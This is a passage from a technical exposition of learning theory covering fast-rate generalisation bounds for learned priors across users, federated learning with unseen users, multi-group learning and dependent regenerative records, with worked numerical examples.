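Here G is the expected value, over new users, of the smallest possible sum of a posterior ρ's excess risk and KL(ρ‖π)/λ, where π is the best candidate prior. It shrinks roughly like 1/m, up to a logarithm, and is smaller when the prior suits the population. The last term accounts for not knowing which candidate is best. It is of order 1/N, whereas a slow-rate argument at the upper level gives 1/√N.

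The constants are large. For ten candidate priors and 1,000 users, the last term is 0.21. Using Hoeffding's inequality at the upper level would replace it with 2√((ln M)/(2N)) = 0.068 and reduce the factor in front of G from 4 to 2. The last term of the fast bound is smaller than its Hoeffding counterpart only above about 9,500 users. Because of the factor 4, the fast bound is nonexact in the sense used earlier, so it does not show that the learned prior approaches the performance of the best candidate at a rate of 1/N. This matters less here because G shrinks as m grows.

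The upper-level condition doesn't repair a slow rate within each user. If the Bernstein condition fails for the users' own data, the bound becomes

2G + λ/(4m) + 2·(1 + 8e)·(ln M)/N,

and λ has to be of order √m to balance the first two terms. Suppose that the best candidate prior contains each user's best predictor at a KL cost of 3, and that m = 1,000. The part of the bound that remains with infinitely many earlier users is 0.024 if the within-user condition holds with K = 1, and 0.077 if it fails. Only more data from the new user can reduce it.

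Riou and colleagues say the within-user condition is trivially satisfied when the set of predictors is finite. This is true for one user with a single best predictor, but the theorem needs the same K for practically all users. A large population will usually include some users whose best predictors are nearly tied, and who therefore have a large K.

Learning a prior helps when users resemble each other. Suppose there are a thousand filters and every user's best filter is one of the same five, but the analyst doesn't know which five. With K = 1 and m = 100, learning separately for each user with a uniform prior gives a bound of 0.28. A prior learned from 100,000 users gives a bound of 0.16, of which 0.03 comes from learning the prior. With fewer than about 22,000 users, the learned prior gives a worse bound than the uniform one.

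Riou and colleagues also study normal priors over d parameters. Let S be the mean squared distance of the users' best parameters from their average. If S is at most m/N, the excess risk is of order (d + ln N)/N, with no separate term in 1/m. Otherwise it is of order (d·ln m + S)/m + d/N. For m = 100 and N = 1,000, the threshold is S = 0.1. If users vary by any fixed amount, m/N eventually falls below S as N grows, and the 1/m term returns. With a mixture of several normal distributions, each user's best parameters only need to be near one of the centres, but finding out which one adds a term of order 1/m.

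All these bounds hold on average over samples, and the theorem requires exact Gibbs posteriors for every user. In practice, analysts often have to use the best approximation from a simpler family, such as normal distributions. The score is then no longer the logarithm of an average over the prior, so the mixing argument fails. Riou and colleagues leave open which approximations preserve the result. They note that Jiechao Guan, Yong Liu and Zhiwu Lu had earlier obtained fast rates in the number of tasks, but needed an additional Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.

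### Federated learning and unseen users

In federated learning, many devices train one shared model without sending their raw data to a central server. Many of the model's users never took part in training. Hu, Li and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Federated Learning*, separate the excess risk for participating users from that for new users. They study the model with the lowest empirical risk, not a PAC-Bayesian posterior, under the two-level sampling described above.

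For participating users, the population is the set of N users already in the sample, and the only uncertainty comes from their m observations each. Under a Bernstein condition with β = 1, Hu and colleagues obtain an excess risk of order 1/(Nm), up to logarithms. For new users, the sampling of users adds a second term, and the order becomes

1/(Nm) + 1/N.

With N = 1,000 users and m = 100 observations per user, the bound for new users is 1/(Nm) + 1/N = 0.00101, ignoring constants. Doubling the observations per user reduces it to 0.001005, while doubling the users reduces it to 0.000505. Without the Bernstein conditions, the bounds are of order 1/√(Nm) for participating users and 1/√(Nm) + 1/√N for new ones.

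The result needs two Bernstein conditions, one for the average of the participating users' distributions and the best model for those users, and one for the whole population and its best model. Both bound the mean squared difference between predictions, which for a Lipschitz loss also bounds the mean squared excess loss. Squared loss on a convex class satisfies both conditions without any assumption about how users differ, because the derivation for that case holds for every data distribution.

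For 0–1 loss, disagreement between users can make the constant in the population condition very large, as in the newsletter example. Hu and colleagues also note that when users differ greatly, even the best shared model has high risk.

A small empirical risk can also give a fast rate, as with the first-order bounds. *Generalization in Federated Learning* gives such bounds for two-level sampling, using conditional mutual information, a measure related to the ghost-sample argument described earlier. Its fast bounds match the best known rate when the empirical risk is small. It also shows how a privacy constraint can imply a generalisation guarantee, since an algorithm that reveals little about its data can't fit them too closely.

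### Groups with different best predictors

A predictor that must do well in each of several groups is a middle case between one predictor for everybody and one for each user. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, study groups that may overlap, such as messages in French and messages sent from phones. In each group g, the predictor is compared with θ_g*, the best predictor in the class for that group. If a share P(g) of messages belongs to g, about n·P(g) observations are relevant, and the slow rate for that group is of order 1/√(n·P(g)).

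Sun and colleagues treat each predictor-group pair as an expert that is active only on messages from its group. An online algorithm weights the experts by their past performance. For a new message, the method draws a predictor according to the averaged weights of the experts active on it. The resulting rule can use different predictors in different regions, so it usually lies outside the class.

Their Bernstein condition for a group has the usual form E[X²] ≤ K·E[X], restricted to that group and with θ_g* as the comparator. But it must hold for every weighting of the experts, not just for the individual predictors in the class. Under this condition, the excess risk for the group is of order 1/(n·P(g)), up to logarithms and a factor K + 1. The same rule still achieves the slow rate in groups where the condition fails, and using it doesn't require knowing which groups those are.

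As in the ordinary case, the condition holds with K = 1 if θ_g* makes no errors in the group, and in classification with K = 1/h if θ_g* is the Bayes classifier there and the margin is at least h. For other losses, it holds with K = 1/gap if θ_g* beats every alternative by at least some gap in each region where group membership is constant.

A small example shows that a gap over the whole group is not enough. One third of messages are in French but not from phones, one third are from phones but not in French, and one third are both. The class contains two filters. The first is always right on the French-only messages and always wrong on the phone-only messages, and the second does the reverse. On messages in both groups, the first filter predicts "spam" and the second predicts "not spam", and the true label is almost equally likely to be either.

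The first filter is clearly the best for French messages and the second for phone messages, with gaps of about 1/2 and K of about 2. A rule that serves both groups must also label the messages they share. If it labels them "not spam" when spam is slightly more likely, it does worse on French messages than the first filter, and if it labels them "spam" when spam is slightly less likely, it does worse on phone messages than the second. With 10,000 messages, about 3,300 are in both groups. For an imbalance of one standard error, the majority label is wrong about 16% of the time, and when it is wrong, one group's error rate is 0.9 percentage points higher than with its best filter.

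Sun and colleagues prove a lower bound for this weakened condition. They construct a family of classification problems in which every individual predictor satisfies the condition in every group with K = 6, and the best predictor in each group has a positive gap. For every method and sample size, some problem in the family has at least a 28% chance of giving an excess risk of at least 1/(14·√(n·P(g))) in some group. For a group with 1,000 messages, this is 0.2 percentage points.

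The upper bound has much larger constants. For K = 1, n = 10,000, δ = 5% and a group with 1,000 messages, the confidence term alone is 0.40. The theorem also assumes that messages are independent. If all of a user's messages belong to the same group, the algorithm can process one user per round, using that user's average losses, and the number of users in the group replaces the number of messages.

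### One long dependent record

Sometimes the data are a single long record from one user or machine, so counting users gives N = 1. A bound is still possible if the record breaks into independent pieces. The record of a regenerative process does, because the process returns from time to time to a state from which it starts afresh. One example is a mail server that clears its memory whenever its queue is empty. A Markov chain's future depends on the past only through its present state, so the chain starts afresh at each visit to a fixed state.

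Cut the record at these returns. The blocks between them are independent and identically distributed, so they can take the place of users. Let S be the sum of the excess losses in a block, and suppose that no block has more than b observations. Then S/b lies between −1 and 1. Since S² is at most b times the sum of the squared excess losses, a Bernstein condition with β = 1 for single observations passes to S/b with the same K. Applying the fast bound to the blocks, and then converting from blocks to observations, gives

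R(ρ) − R(θ*) ≤ 4KDb/n

for a posterior that does at least as well as θ* on the complete blocks. Here n is the number of blocks times their average length, and R refers to the long-run average loss. The price of dependence is a factor b. With n = 100,000, b = 100, K = 1 and D = 10, the bound is 0.04, as for 1,000 users with 100 messages each. If most blocks are far shorter than the longest one, the factor b is pessimistic.

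Martingale inequalities, which allow each observation to depend on earlier ones, can avoid this factor, but they control a different quantity, the gap between the observed losses and their expected values given the past, averaged over the record. A fast rate then requires the Bernstein condition to hold given every possible past. In the newsletter example, the condition fails after a user's first answer, because for 49% of users the comparator is then certain to be wrong and the expected excess loss is −1. Even where the condition holds, the guarantee concerns the situations in this record, and a new user may face different ones.
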